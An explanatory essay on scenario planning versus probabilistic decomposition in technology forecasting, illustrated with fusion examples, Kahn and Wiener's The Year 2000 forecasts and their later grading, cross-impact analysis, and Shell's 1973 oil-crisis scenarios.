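# Scenario Planning and Decomposition in Forecasting Transformative Technologies

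## What the two methods are and how they differ

Scenario planning and decomposition are two ways of thinking about a technology's distant future. Decomposition splits the possible outcomes into parts, gives each part a probability, and combines the probabilities. Scenario planning describes several contrasting futures, usually without estimating how likely each is, and tests plans against them. Both methods took shape in the 1950s and 1960s among military analysts, government planners and business-school teachers. Forecasters now apply both to transformative technologies, those that would change how a whole society lives and works, such as fusion power or advanced artificial intelligence.

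### Splitting a question into parts

A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. For example, "commercial fusion power arrives before 2040", "it arrives between 2040 and 2050" and "it arrives later or never" form a partition. The words "or never" make the last outcome a catch-all category, which covers whatever the others miss. The probabilities in a partition must sum to 1, so a forecaster who raises one has to lower another.

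A chain decomposition finds the probability of an event by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, each given that the earlier steps happened. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose the question is whether anyone will sell fusion electricity at a competitive price by 2050. A forecaster might name three steps, all with that deadline, and estimate the probability of each given the ones before it. An experimental machine must deliver more electricity than it uses (0.6), a full-size plant must run reliably (0.5), and the plant's power must be cheap enough to compete (0.4). These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for any others.

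| Outcome by 2050 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No machine delivers net electricity | 1 − 0.6 | 0.40 |
| A machine does, but no full-size plant runs reliably | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| A plant runs reliably, but its power costs too much | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Commercial fusion power | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.12 |

The four rows cover every outcome without overlapping, so the forecaster can add their probabilities. The chance that some plant runs reliably, regardless of price, is 0.18 + 0.12, or 0.30.

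Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if every step is necessary. If fusion could become commercial by a route that skips one of the three steps, then 0.12 is too low and that route needs its own branch. Each probability after the first must also be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Magee's *Decision Trees for Decision-Making* (1964) gives the example of a chemical company that puts a 60% chance on demand for a new product starting high and staying high, 10% on it starting high and then falling, and 30% on it being low throughout. The chance of a high start is therefore 70%, and the chance that a high start lasts is 60 ÷ 70, or about 86%. Multiplying 0.70 by 0.86 gives the original 0.60. Multiplying 0.70 by the overall 60% chance of lasting high demand would give 0.42, well below the correct figure.

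A story in which fusion succeeds has to include all three steps, so its probability is at most 0.12. If the story also puts the first plant in Japan, and the forecaster thinks Japan has a one-in-four chance of being first, given success, the probability drops to 0.03. If the plant also has a private owner, at even odds, it drops to 0.015. Each new detail multiplies the probability by a number that cannot exceed 1, and the probability stays the same only when the rest of the story already guarantees the detail. The same applies to stories of failure. The most likely row in the table has a probability of 0.40, and any particular account of how the experimental machines disappointed everyone must have a lower probability.

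### Describing futures in words

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found that published definitions of the word agree fairly well, although scholars in the field have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what it means. They searched the literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", pulled out 405 passages, kept 77 as real definitions, and counted the words in them. In these definitions, a scenario concerns the future, particularly outside forces that the planner does not control. It is possible, plausible and consistent with itself, and it takes the form of a narrative. It also belongs to a set of scenarios that differ in ways that matter.

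Scenario planning uses a set of scenarios, whereas a single-story forecast is one detailed, dated narrative that its authors offer as their best guess. The two can read alike, but they make different claims and are open to different criticisms. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* answers the charge that scenarios lose touch with reality by pointing out that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and adds that for some purposes errors in the particulars hardly matter. That reply is a weaker defense of a published best guess. Its authors can fairly say that a best guess need only be more probable than its rivals, not probable in itself, and the fusion table supports them. But readers need to know how improbable the guess is, and a narrative without numbers omits this.

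There are many ways to produce a set of scenarios. Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, compared thirteen published attempts to classify them and found no agreed scheme. Three broad traditions cover most of the ground:

- Stories built by judgement: a group of people discusses what is driving events and writes a few contrasting narratives, a practice known as intuitive logics.
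- Combinations of factors: analysts list several uncertain factors, give each a few possible values, and treat each combination of values as a scenario.
- Model runs: analysts feed different assumptions into a computer model and treat the output of each run as a scenario.

The traditions mix in practice. Wright and Goodwin's *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* sets out the usual steps of intuitive logics, which include building a small grid of combinations. The team first lists what it regards as already determined and what it regards as critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter greatly to the outcome but whose course is unknown. It draws arrows of influence between the items and groups them into more or less independent clusters. It then picks the two clusters with the most impact and uncertainty, gives each two contrasting outcomes, and writes a story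 for each of the four combinations. An electricity company thinking about fusion might choose the price of fusion power (low or high) and electricity demand (growing fast or flat). Finally, the team asks how its existing strategy would fare in each of the four worlds.

If "cheap" and "dear" cover every possible price, and "fast" and "flat" every rate of growth, then the four cells of a grid like this are a partition, and a forecaster could give them probabilities that sum to 1. The stories written inside the cells are not a partition, though the grid can make them look like one. Each story follows one of the countless paths that would end in the same cell, which is why Wright and Goodwin call the likelihood of any one detailed scenario infinitesimal. They also worry about what a grid leaves out, since a different pair of uncertainties might have produced four quite different stories.

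Adding more factors helps with that, but it soon produces more scenarios than anyone can write or read. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on AI strategy, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors and a total of 47 values, which yield 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each factor and used a computational method to reduce the answers to four scenarios, so the quality of those scenarios depends on the quality of the experts' opinions.

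### Where the methods came from

The word "scenario" entered planning through Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, a research organisation founded in 1946 to work for the US Air Force. Hollywood had dropped the term in favour of "screenplay". Spaniol and Rowland repeat an account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it for Kahn's hypothetical stories because it sounded more dignified. Kahn reportedly liked it because it emphasised making up a story rather than forecasting. His early scenarios were about how a nuclear war might start, spread or stop. He founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and in *The Year 2000* (1967), written with Anthony Wiener, he applied the technique to the world in general. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces its move from thermonuclear defence projects into company planning from the late 1960s on, and calls it a "non-calculative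 technique".

Decision trees began as a teaching aid. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that his students at Harvard Business School were bright but had little mathematics, so he drew most problems as trees, with branches for choices and for chance events. By 1964 he was teaching a course in "decision analysis", a name that Ronald Howard at Stanford came up with independently. The approach differed from the statistics of the day in using judged probabilities, which express how strongly an expert believes something and don't require a long run of past cases.

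The histories of the two methods overlap. Hughes describes how Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the cross-impact matrix at RAND. This tool uses the probabilities of individual events to estimate which combinations are most likely. Raiffa spent the summer of 1964 at RAND, reviewing the methods behind its reports. The French planner Pierre Massé appears in both histories. Hughes counts him among the leaders of *la prospective*, a French school of futures thinking that began in 1957 and focused more on building a desirable future than on predicting the probable one. Magee quotes him on why a planner should see a problem as a tree of decisions.

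### A number to score and a situation to plan for

Decomposition produces a probability, which anyone can score once the deadline has passed. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave commercial fusion by 2050 a probability of 0.12 would score about 0.774 if it arrived by then and about 0.014 if it did not. Answering 0.5 to every question scores exactly 0.25, a useful benchmark. Convergence Analysis reports a score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus, only slightly better than that benchmark.

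Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of a hundred events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 12%, about twelve occur. A single score is little evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Raiffa and his colleagues encountered poor calibration early, when they began collecting probabilities from engineers and marketing specialists at firms such as DuPont and Ford. They asked for ranges that should have contained the true value half the time, but the experts were overconfident, and their ranges contained it about a third of the time.

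How much this matters depends on the decision. In Magee's example, a chemical company can build a large plant for $3 million, or a small one for $1.3 million and perhaps expand it later. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the large plant an expected gain of $3.6 million and the small one $2.4 million, so the company should build the large one. But if 14 percentage points of probability moved from lasting high demand to low demand, with everything else unchanged, the small plant would have the higher expected gain. Experts as overconfident as Raiffa's could easily be wrong by that much.

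A scenario planner would use the same figures without the probabilities. If demand stays high for ten years, the large plant nets $7 million and the small one, expanded after two years, nets $3 million. If demand is low throughout, the large plant loses $2 million and the small one still nets $2.7 million. The comparison shows how much the large plant depends on high demand, and it might prompt someone to look for a third design. It doesn't settle which plant to build, since a company that can absorb a loss and thinks high demand is likely may still want the large one.

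Wright and Goodwin base their case for scenarios on the lack of well-calibrated probabilities for unprecedented events. When such probabilities are available, they write, decision theory can use them, even if the range of possible outcomes is wide. Weather forecasters have them because they learn within a day or so whether they were right. Nobody has had that kind of practice with unprecedented events, and without past cases there is no way to check how far to trust a probability. On this view, planners leave out probabilities to avoid relying on numbers that nobody can test.

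Scenarios are hard to score. Their writers don't claim they will come true, so a Brier score can't be applied to them. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), introducing a set of new studies in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, concede that the field has no standard objective criteria for judging a scenario's quality. In the LessWrong post *Claim*, VipulNaik (2014) accepts that numerical forecasts are easier to prove wrong but still prefers scenarios for thinking about AI, because a number given without much thought creates a false sense of precision, whereas a detailed scenario makes the expert work through how the pieces fit together. One reader replied that this was a false choice and asked why anyone wouldn't do both.

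The performance of both methods can be judged by their accuracy, their completeness, and their effects on forecasters and on decisions. It is less obvious what accuracy means for a set of scenarios. Completeness depends on whether the branches or stories included what actually happened, or left it in a catch-all category that nobody had thought much about. Splitting a question into parts and telling a story about it both change how likely people think things are, though not necessarily for the better. Even a method that does well on all these counts is of little use if the people who commissioned the exercise make the same decision they would have made without it.

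## The Year 2000 (1967): scenarios, a list of inventions and how they turned out

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* contains both scenarios and a list of separate predictions, and both can now be compared with what happened. The scenarios are a "surprise-free" world and eight variations on it. The list names one hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century. Shortly before the book appeared, they described their methods for both in an article for *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

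### A standard world and eight variations

Kahn and Wiener began with thirteen trends in Western society that they expected to last at least another 33 years. These included economic growth, urbanisation, rising literacy and the growing capacity for mass destruction. They then listed the main events of 1900 to 1933 and of 1933 to 1966, including two world wars and the Great Depression. They thought that forecasters in 1900 or 1933 would probably have missed most of these events. Finally, they projected quantities such as population and national output for the larger countries.

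Kahn and Wiener combined all this into a "surprise-free" projection, meaning "one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility". They extended existing trends but adjusted them for other considerations. The trends implied a world population of about 7.2 billion in 2000, for example, but they projected 6.4 billion. (The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.) A more detailed version, the Standard World, ranked countries by income and put about half of all Americans in three vast urban regions, nicknamed Boswash, Chipitts and Sansan.

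The eight variations fall into three families. In the first, countries consult each other and control their weapons. The second is almost as peaceful and prosperous, but countries coordinate little. The third is more troubled and violent, but the main powers still avoid a large war. Within the second and third families, Kahn and Wiener changed one theme at a time, such as whether Communism was losing strength or whether Europe or Japan was gaining it.

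Kahn and Wiener did not claim that any of these worlds would come about. They wrote that over such a long period no particular course of events may look more likely than another, so anyone who wants to explore predictions must to some extent "make them up". They also thought it would be very surprising if 33 years passed without many surprises. The surprise-free world was therefore unlikely by their own account, though they could think of no specific world that was more likely.

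### One hundred innovations

The list took less work. Kahn and Wiener compiled it with the help of four people. The first 25 items were innovations that most readers would welcome, and the next 25 were controversial. Kahn and Wiener included the last 50 partly to show how easy it was to list 100 items. In the article they wrote that innovation would "almost certainly occur" in all 100 areas, but they gave no probabilities for individual items and few reasons.

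The items vary greatly in how specific they are. "Permanent inhabited undersea installations" and "programmed dreams" are definite claims, but "new techniques in the education of children" could hardly fail to come true. The list is a hundred separate yes-or-no forecasts with the same deadline rather than a partition of possible outcomes, since all the innovations could happen, or none of them.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade these forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains the procedure. Each expert independently gave each item a mark from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 wrong, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright averaged the eight marks and counted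 an item as accurate if the average was 2 or lower.

About 45% of the items passed. The experts gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst marks to cheap missile defence, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and human hibernation, which was on the list twice. Andy Hines, who runs the foresight programme at the University of Houston, later graded the list and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% were close.

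Albright also sorted the items into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field. Albright suggests that steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, may have made computing easier to predict. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that someone in 1966 who expected materials, transport and medicines to keep changing at their historic pace would have predicted far more than happened, and that the Hudson Institute did exactly this. Electronics, according to Kay, was the one large area where the same assumption would have led to predicting too little. If Kay is right, Kahn and Wiener did well on computers less because of any special insight than because computing was the one field that kept up with their expectations. The sociologist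 Daniel Bell, who chaired the project behind the *Daedalus* issue, expected less change, and wrote in its opening article that, as far as gadgets went, the United States of 2000 would be more like that of 1967 than different.

### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how likely Kahn and Wiener thought the innovations were. Muehlhauser reports that they wrote in the book that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each item succeeding before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. He takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen. He admits that this is hard to believe, given how radical some of them are, and that the book elsewhere denies trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future".

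His best evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If all hundred main items were more likely than these, each must have had a probability above 83%.

The Brier score shows how much the choice of reading matters. If Kahn and Wiener had given every item a probability of 0.9 and 45 had come true, their score would have been:

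(45 × 0.1² + 55 × 0.9²) ÷ 100 = 0.45

At a probability of 0.83, the score would have been about 0.39. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, on which a "great likelihood" could be as low as 65%, which would have given about 0.29. All three scores are worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. The charge of overconfidence therefore holds even on the milder readings, provided the list is treated as a set of forecasts.

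### Problems with grading old forecasts

Albright's marks combine whether an innovation happened with how impressive it was to predict. The scale has no mark for an easy prediction that came true. Averaging the marks can also hide the majority's view. If five experts gave an item a 1 and three gave it a 4, the average would be 2.125, and the item would count as a failure even though most of the panel considered it a remarkable success.

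The experts also differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had happened. Muehlhauser notes that they agreed most on plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". He also notes that nobody polled other experts about the same innovations in 1967, so we can't tell whether a correct forecast showed foresight or repeated what engineers already believed. Some of the hundred items also depended on the same trend. Business computers, shared computers, home computers and computerised teaching all required computers to get cheaper, so being right about that could make several forecasts correct.

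Fred Iklé raised a more basic objection in the same issue of Daedalus. He wrote that many predictions that come true are trivial or useless, so predictions cannot be judged only by the share that come true. Someone choosing between policies needs to know what each would lead to, and a list of inventions provides little of that information.

Other studies of old forecasts have similar weaknesses but agree with Albright on some points. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of technology, which make up much of a scenario, did significantly worse than predictions about the technology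 itself.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found, as Albright had, that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but its data could not show why. This difference makes it risky to rank forecasting methods by their past success. People who extrapolate curves need something with a long record, such as computing speed, and tend to leave questions without data to panels of experts. Extrapolation could then look like the better method only because people used it on easier questions.

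Accuracy scores also depend on who does the grading. Hines puts his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for himself and said most of his other forecasts were close. Those forecasts may have been better or easier than Kahn and Wiener's, or graded more leniently.

### Why the scenarios have no score

A panel like Albright's could not have graded the Standard World or its variations. Each world contains dozens of linked claims about incomes, alliances, values and cities, and the panel would have had to decide how many wrong claims made the whole world wrong. Kahn and Wiener also gave no probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked. They expected every variation to be wrong as a description of the whole period, because real events would probably switch between themes that each variation kept separate. A forecast that tells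 a single story, such as *AI 2027*, is easier to grade.

The population projection was close, but the scenario built around it missed major political changes. In the Standard World, the Soviet Union of 2000 has 350 million people and an "early postindustrial" economy, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia belong to the same income group, but none of the three countries existed by then.

None of the eight variations included the break-up of a superpower, which later happened. Kahn and Wiener assumed in all their worlds that the borders of long-established nations would hardly change. They had named revolution and civil strife among the surprises that their projection left out, so they knew there was a gap. They also said that the variations stayed within or fairly close to the surprise-free projection. That made the set too narrow for what the Hudson Institute says scenarios are meant to do,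 which is to draw attention to a wider range of possibilities and counter "carry-over" thinking, the habit of picturing the future as too much like the present.

### Turning a list of events into scenarios

Cross-impact analysis was an attempt to get both scenarios and probabilities from the same list of events. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, traces it to a game called *Future*, which he and Olaf Helmer designed for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company in the mid-1960s. Each card named a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the probabilities of other events. At the end, the cards for all the events that had happened made up the scenario. In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward programmed a computer to play the game many times. The share of plays in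 which an event occurred became its new probability.

With n yes-or-no events there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so ten events give 1,024 scenarios, which together form a partition. To show how the probabilities work with two events, let A be "computers are common in homes by 2000" and B be "home education by computer is common by 2000", both similar to items on Kahn and Wiener's list. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.4, but would give B a probability of 0.7 if A happened.

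| Scenario | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.35 |
| A without B | 0.5 − 0.35 | 0.15 |
| B without A | 0.4 − 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 1 − 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the forecaster had treated the events as unrelated, the probability of both would have been only 0.20 (0.5 × 0.4), and the probability of neither would have been 0.30. The link between the events makes it much more likely that both happen or neither does.

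Now suppose the forecaster had said that B would have a probability of 0.9 if A happened. The probability of both would then be 0.45, which is impossible, because B has a probability of only 0.4 in total. Gordon gives a formula for the permitted range:

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) ÷ P(A) ≤ P(B given A) ≤ P(B) ÷ P(A)

The lower limit here is below zero, so it rules nothing out, but the upper limit is 0.8. To keep the estimate of 0.9, the forecaster would have to raise the probability of B to at least 0.45 or lower that of A to about 0.44. Gordon considers what people learn from such corrections one of the method's main benefits.

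The formula misses some contradictions, including one in Gordon's own example. In an imagined study of the chemical industry, a sixfold expansion in the use of plastics has a probability of 0.15, and greater government intervention in innovation has a probability of 0.20. Expansion raises the probability of intervention to 0.30, while intervention lowers the probability of expansion to 0.10. These numbers conflict if they are read as conditional probabilities, because the probability of both events is 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 when calculated one way and 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 when calculated the other. They do make sense as a description of causes, since more plastic might provoke regulation, which might then limit the use of plastic.

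Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, acknowledge that experts find it hard to give fully consistent answers. Their method uses a ratio that shows how many times more likely one event becomes when another is known to happen. For home computers and home education, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75. By the laws of probability, it must be the same whichever of the two events is known to happen. Using one ratio for each pair of events would prevent the contradiction in the plastics example.

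The number of conditional judgements required grows quickly, from 90 for ten events to 1,560 for forty, and Gordon thinks people may tire before finishing that many. Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations would have required 9,900. Even complete and consistent answers about pairs of events don't determine most of the scenario probabilities. For ten events, those answers fix 55 independent numbers, but specifying the probabilities of all 1,024 scenarios takes 1,023. The rest depend on how three or more events interact, which Gordon concedes the method leaves out.

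The early programs sampled scenarios instead of listing them all. Roponen and Salo point out that this works badly for improbable scenarios, which rarely appear in the sample but could have serious consequences. Later methods calculated scenario probabilities directly. Duperrin and Godet developed one at France's atomic energy commission while studying the future of nuclear power, described in *Prospective des systèmes* (1974). It tested experts' probabilities for consistency and ranked the possible states of the energy system, so that the most likely could serve as scenarios.

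Cross-impact analysis assumes that people judge conditional probabilities better than they judge the events directly, an assumption Gordon calls unproved. He also warns that any influence missing from the list of events is missing from the whole study. A cross-impact analysis of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations would have covered every combination of them, from lasers to artificial moons, but no scenario would have included the end of the Soviet Union, because it was not on the list.

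## Shell and the 1973 oil crisis

Royal Dutch/Shell, the Anglo-Dutch oil company, was an early client of Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute, and its planners adapted his scenarios for business use. After war broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, oil-producing countries cut output and stopped selling to some customers, and the price of oil quadrupled. Shell's planners had presented a scenario of such a crisis to their directors a year earlier. This became the best-known success story in scenario planning, though former Shell employees and historians disagree about what the planners foresaw and how much the company did in response.

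### What the planners did

The standard account comes from Pierre Wack, a French economist who joined Shell's London planning team in 1971. Wack (1985) writes in *Scenarios*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, that Shell had been planning with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Longer-range studies in the late 1960s suggested instead that spare capacity was about to disappear, that the world would depend on the Middle East for any extra oil, and that the Gulf producers would limit output to make their reserves last.

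Wack had first tried scenarios at Shell's French subsidiary. He combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market, into four scenarios, which led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. The London team produced its first four scenarios in 1971. One continued existing trends, and the other three assumed much higher taxes in the producing countries, slow economic growth, or a shift to coal and nuclear power. The directors didn't dispute these scenarios but couldn't see how to use them.

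Wack decided that the team had to separate what was already determined from what was still uncertain. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, he explained, a flood will reach the towns downstream on a predictable schedule. To find the equivalent in oil, the team compared each producing country's reserves with the revenue its government could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. Indonesia needed the money but lacked the reserves. Iran's reserves would start to shrink in the second half of the 1970s, which gave it a reason to want higher prices. Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year. The planners came to see a sharp rise in prices as already determined, because the producers could take advantage of a tight market and hold back output for political reasons, even though oil was not running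 out. They were still uncertain when the rise would come, how large it would be and how governments would react.

In September 1972, Shell's planners presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, supplies were disrupted in 1975, when an agreement on the producers' taxes was due for renegotiation. The B family assumed that enough oil would somehow be available, mainly to show the directors how much would have to go right. The "three miracles" scenario required huge discoveries in every oil province, producers willing to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no wars, accidents or surges in demand. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of sufficient discoveries at 30% in each province. Wack gives no combined figure, but the chance of sufficient discoveries in all of four provinces with unrelated prospects would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The planners were using a chain decomposition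 to persuade the directors that business as usual was far-fetched.

Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. He concluded that a well-researched document was useless unless it changed a manager's "microcosm", the mental model the manager used to make decisions. Wack's second *Scenarios* article (1985) opens with him telling a futurist that the futurist's six scenarios were beautifully written but "impenetrable", because managers wouldn't know what to do with them.

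For 1973 the team dropped the B family and treated the disruption as certain. They added two "phantom" scenarios, in which it came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. They also told each part of the business what to expect. Exploration managers were about to lose most of their concessions, and refining and marketing would become a low-growth industry.

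Wack says that Shell responded by giving its national companies more freedom over their own decisions and by warning the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Kleiner (2003) adds in *The man who saw the future*, published in strategy+business, that managers revived everyday cost-saving practices that had lapsed during the boom. Jefferson (2022) writes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that the early scenarios also encouraged Shell to invest in coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of reactor, but it sold its share back in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, recalls that the scenarios influenced investment in refining and chemicals mainly by reducing unjustified optimism.

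### The two-axis method

The procedure that most people now associate with Shell is simpler than Wack's. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted it at the consultancy Global Business Network. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, say that grids of this sort were never central to Shell's own practice. (Wilkinson had worked on Shell's scenario team, and Kupers had been an executive there.) The grid closely resembles the French exercise that Wack had found unhelpful. A guide from the forecasting company Stratfor sets out the steps of intuitive logics with a focal question at the start and signposts at the end:

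1. Choose a focal question, such as whether to build a factory outside São Paulo.
2. List the driving forces that could affect the answer. A team may come up with 70 or 80, from customers and competitors to wars and migration.
3. Vote on which forces are most important to the question and most uncertain, and group those that are closely related.
4. Make the top two into the axes of a grid of four worlds.
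5. Write a story for each world. Workshop participants might supply imagined newspaper headlines, which a small team spends weeks or months turning into narratives.
6. Work out what the organisation should do in each world, and test its existing plans in all four. It can start at once on anything that works in every world.
7. Choose signposts, early signs that one of the worlds is arriving, and watch for them.

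A Detroit carmaker did this exercise in 1984, with fuel prices on one axis and consumer values on the other. It had long planned for only one of the four resulting scenarios, cheap fuel and traditional tastes. Considering the other three led the company to think harder about small cars, minivans and SUVs.

The carmaker's four worlds would form a partition only if both axes had a clear dividing line, which would require a precise definition of "traditional" consumer values. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a simplified version of the oil crisis with two clear axes: whether OPEC, the producers' cartel, stays united or splits, and whether the region is at war or at peace. The table gives each combination an invented probability and one story that would fit it.

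| Combination | Probability | One story that fits it | Probability of the story, given the combination | Overall probability of the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United, war | 0.30 | The US resupplies Israel and OPEC imposes an embargo | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| United, peace | 0.40 | OPEC's members agree on gradual price rises | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Split, war | 0.10 | Producers outside the war pump more to replace lost supplies | 0.30 | 0.03 |
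| Split, peace | 0.20 | OPEC falls apart and economic growth continues | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The probabilities of the four combinations add up to 1, but those of the stories add up to only 0.25. The other 0.75 is the probability of reaching one of the combinations by a route that nobody wrote down. A company that tests its plans against the embargo story has covered only a fifth of the probability in that row.

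Shell's actual 1973 scenarios were not a partition either, because both could come partly true at once. Governments left the crisis to the market in one and intervened in the other. Wack expected every country to do some of both, with West Germany leaning towards the market and France towards intervention.

### Why the planners left out probabilities

Jefferson reports that Shell's planners issued a probabilistic forecast of the producers' tax take in January 1971, in which they apparently couldn't conceive of oil costing more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975. It reached $13, by Kleiner's figures. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right in calm periods, so managers learn to rely on them, and then the forecasts fail during the big changes that make whole strategies obsolete.

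The planners also worried that if they ranked one future as the most likely, managers might plan for it and forget the others. Wilkinson and Kupers say that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland therefore asked only that scenarios be plausible, and that Shell generally avoided favouring one over another. Managers still looked for a best guess, even without numbers. When Shell presented three scenarios, as it often did by the mid-1970s, they were tempted to pick the middle one. From 1989, the planners usually presented two.

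Kleiner had a similar experience as a consultant to an internet company during the dot-com boom. He and his clients wrote three scenarios of easy success and one, called "Gruel", in which investors stopped funding internet businesses. The clients paid little attention to Gruel, and the company did not survive. Kleiner wished he had told them that this future was predetermined, not merely plausible.

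Wack's team made claims about probability without attaching numbers to them. In 1972 they regarded the A family as the most likely outcome, and by 1973 they were telling managers that a disruption was certain. Numbers would also have made the phantom scenarios more useful, since the regret from preparing five years too early matters more if a five-year delay is likely. Laboratory experiments have shown that a vivid story can by itself make an event seem more probable. Climate scientists later disagreed about whether to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios.

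### How much credit the scenarios deserve

Shell (2013), in a book marking forty years of its scenarios, calls the 1973 exercise a "scenario success". Kleiner gives the scenarios some of the credit for Shell's later rise to become one of the two leading oil companies, alongside Exxon. In the late 1960s, *Forbes* had called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the industry because of its weak finances. Wilkinson and Kupers, who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team for a history of its work, write that they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies, despite the mythology about the 1970s.

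The planners' price estimates are also in dispute. Kleiner says they warned in 1972 and early 1973 that oil could rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10. Jefferson, citing the scenario books, says the highest price in the January 1973 set was $6.15. A May 1973 paper described a graver threat to the industrialised world, though its writers called it "an extreme assumption". Wack's 1985 article may also make the story neater than it was. He calls the 1973 scenarios "The Rapids", but Jefferson says a colleague, Gareth Price, coined the term and that it first appeared in October 1974, a year after the embargo. Jefferson has his own stake in this, since he says he had told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12.

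Turnbull (2022) notes in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* that other oil companies also warned governments about shortages, so any advantage Shell had must have come from being better prepared. It had little time to prepare, because its directors saw the A and B families of scenarios only about thirteen months before the embargo, and a new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service. If the scenarios helped, they probably did so after October 1973, by enabling managers to recognise the new situation sooner and stop expanding. Shell's rise in the industry fits this explanation, but it also fits many others, and testing the explanation would require comparing Shell's decisions with those of its rivals.

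Historians disagree about whether the scenarios affected Shell's strategy. Turnbull reports that Bretton Fosbrook doubts they did and attributes Wack's reputation largely to later self-promotion and publicity. Turnbull, who has read Wack's papers, replies that Wack's work did influence the company and that Shell's scenarios also influenced the British government. He argues that Shell promoted energy saving partly to discourage governments from nationalising oil. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives, makes the related argument that the scenarios were a means of convincing managers, governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. Scenarios can do this without being accurate or improving the company's decisions.

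Shell's later record is mixed. In March 1976 Jefferson began to suspect that opposition to the Shah of Iran would bring him down, but only one colleague on the scenario team agreed. The June 1978 scenarios did include a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia, shortly before the Iranian revolution sent prices up again. Accounts of how Shell anticipated the 1986 price collapse differ. Kleiner describes Newland reciting "Humpty Dumpty" to the directors in 1982 to warn them that OPEC would fall apart. Jefferson says that Wack and Newland prepared for the collapse too late, and that his own team in Shell's European organisation had included a price fall in a November 1979 scenario.

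In May 1976 the planners expected nuclear energy to triple by 1980, but within about two years they had ruled out any significant advance because plants took so long to build. They did better with solar power. In January 1977 they named solar panels as the most likely challenger to coal and nuclear, and said their effect would be small until the first few decades of the twenty-first century.

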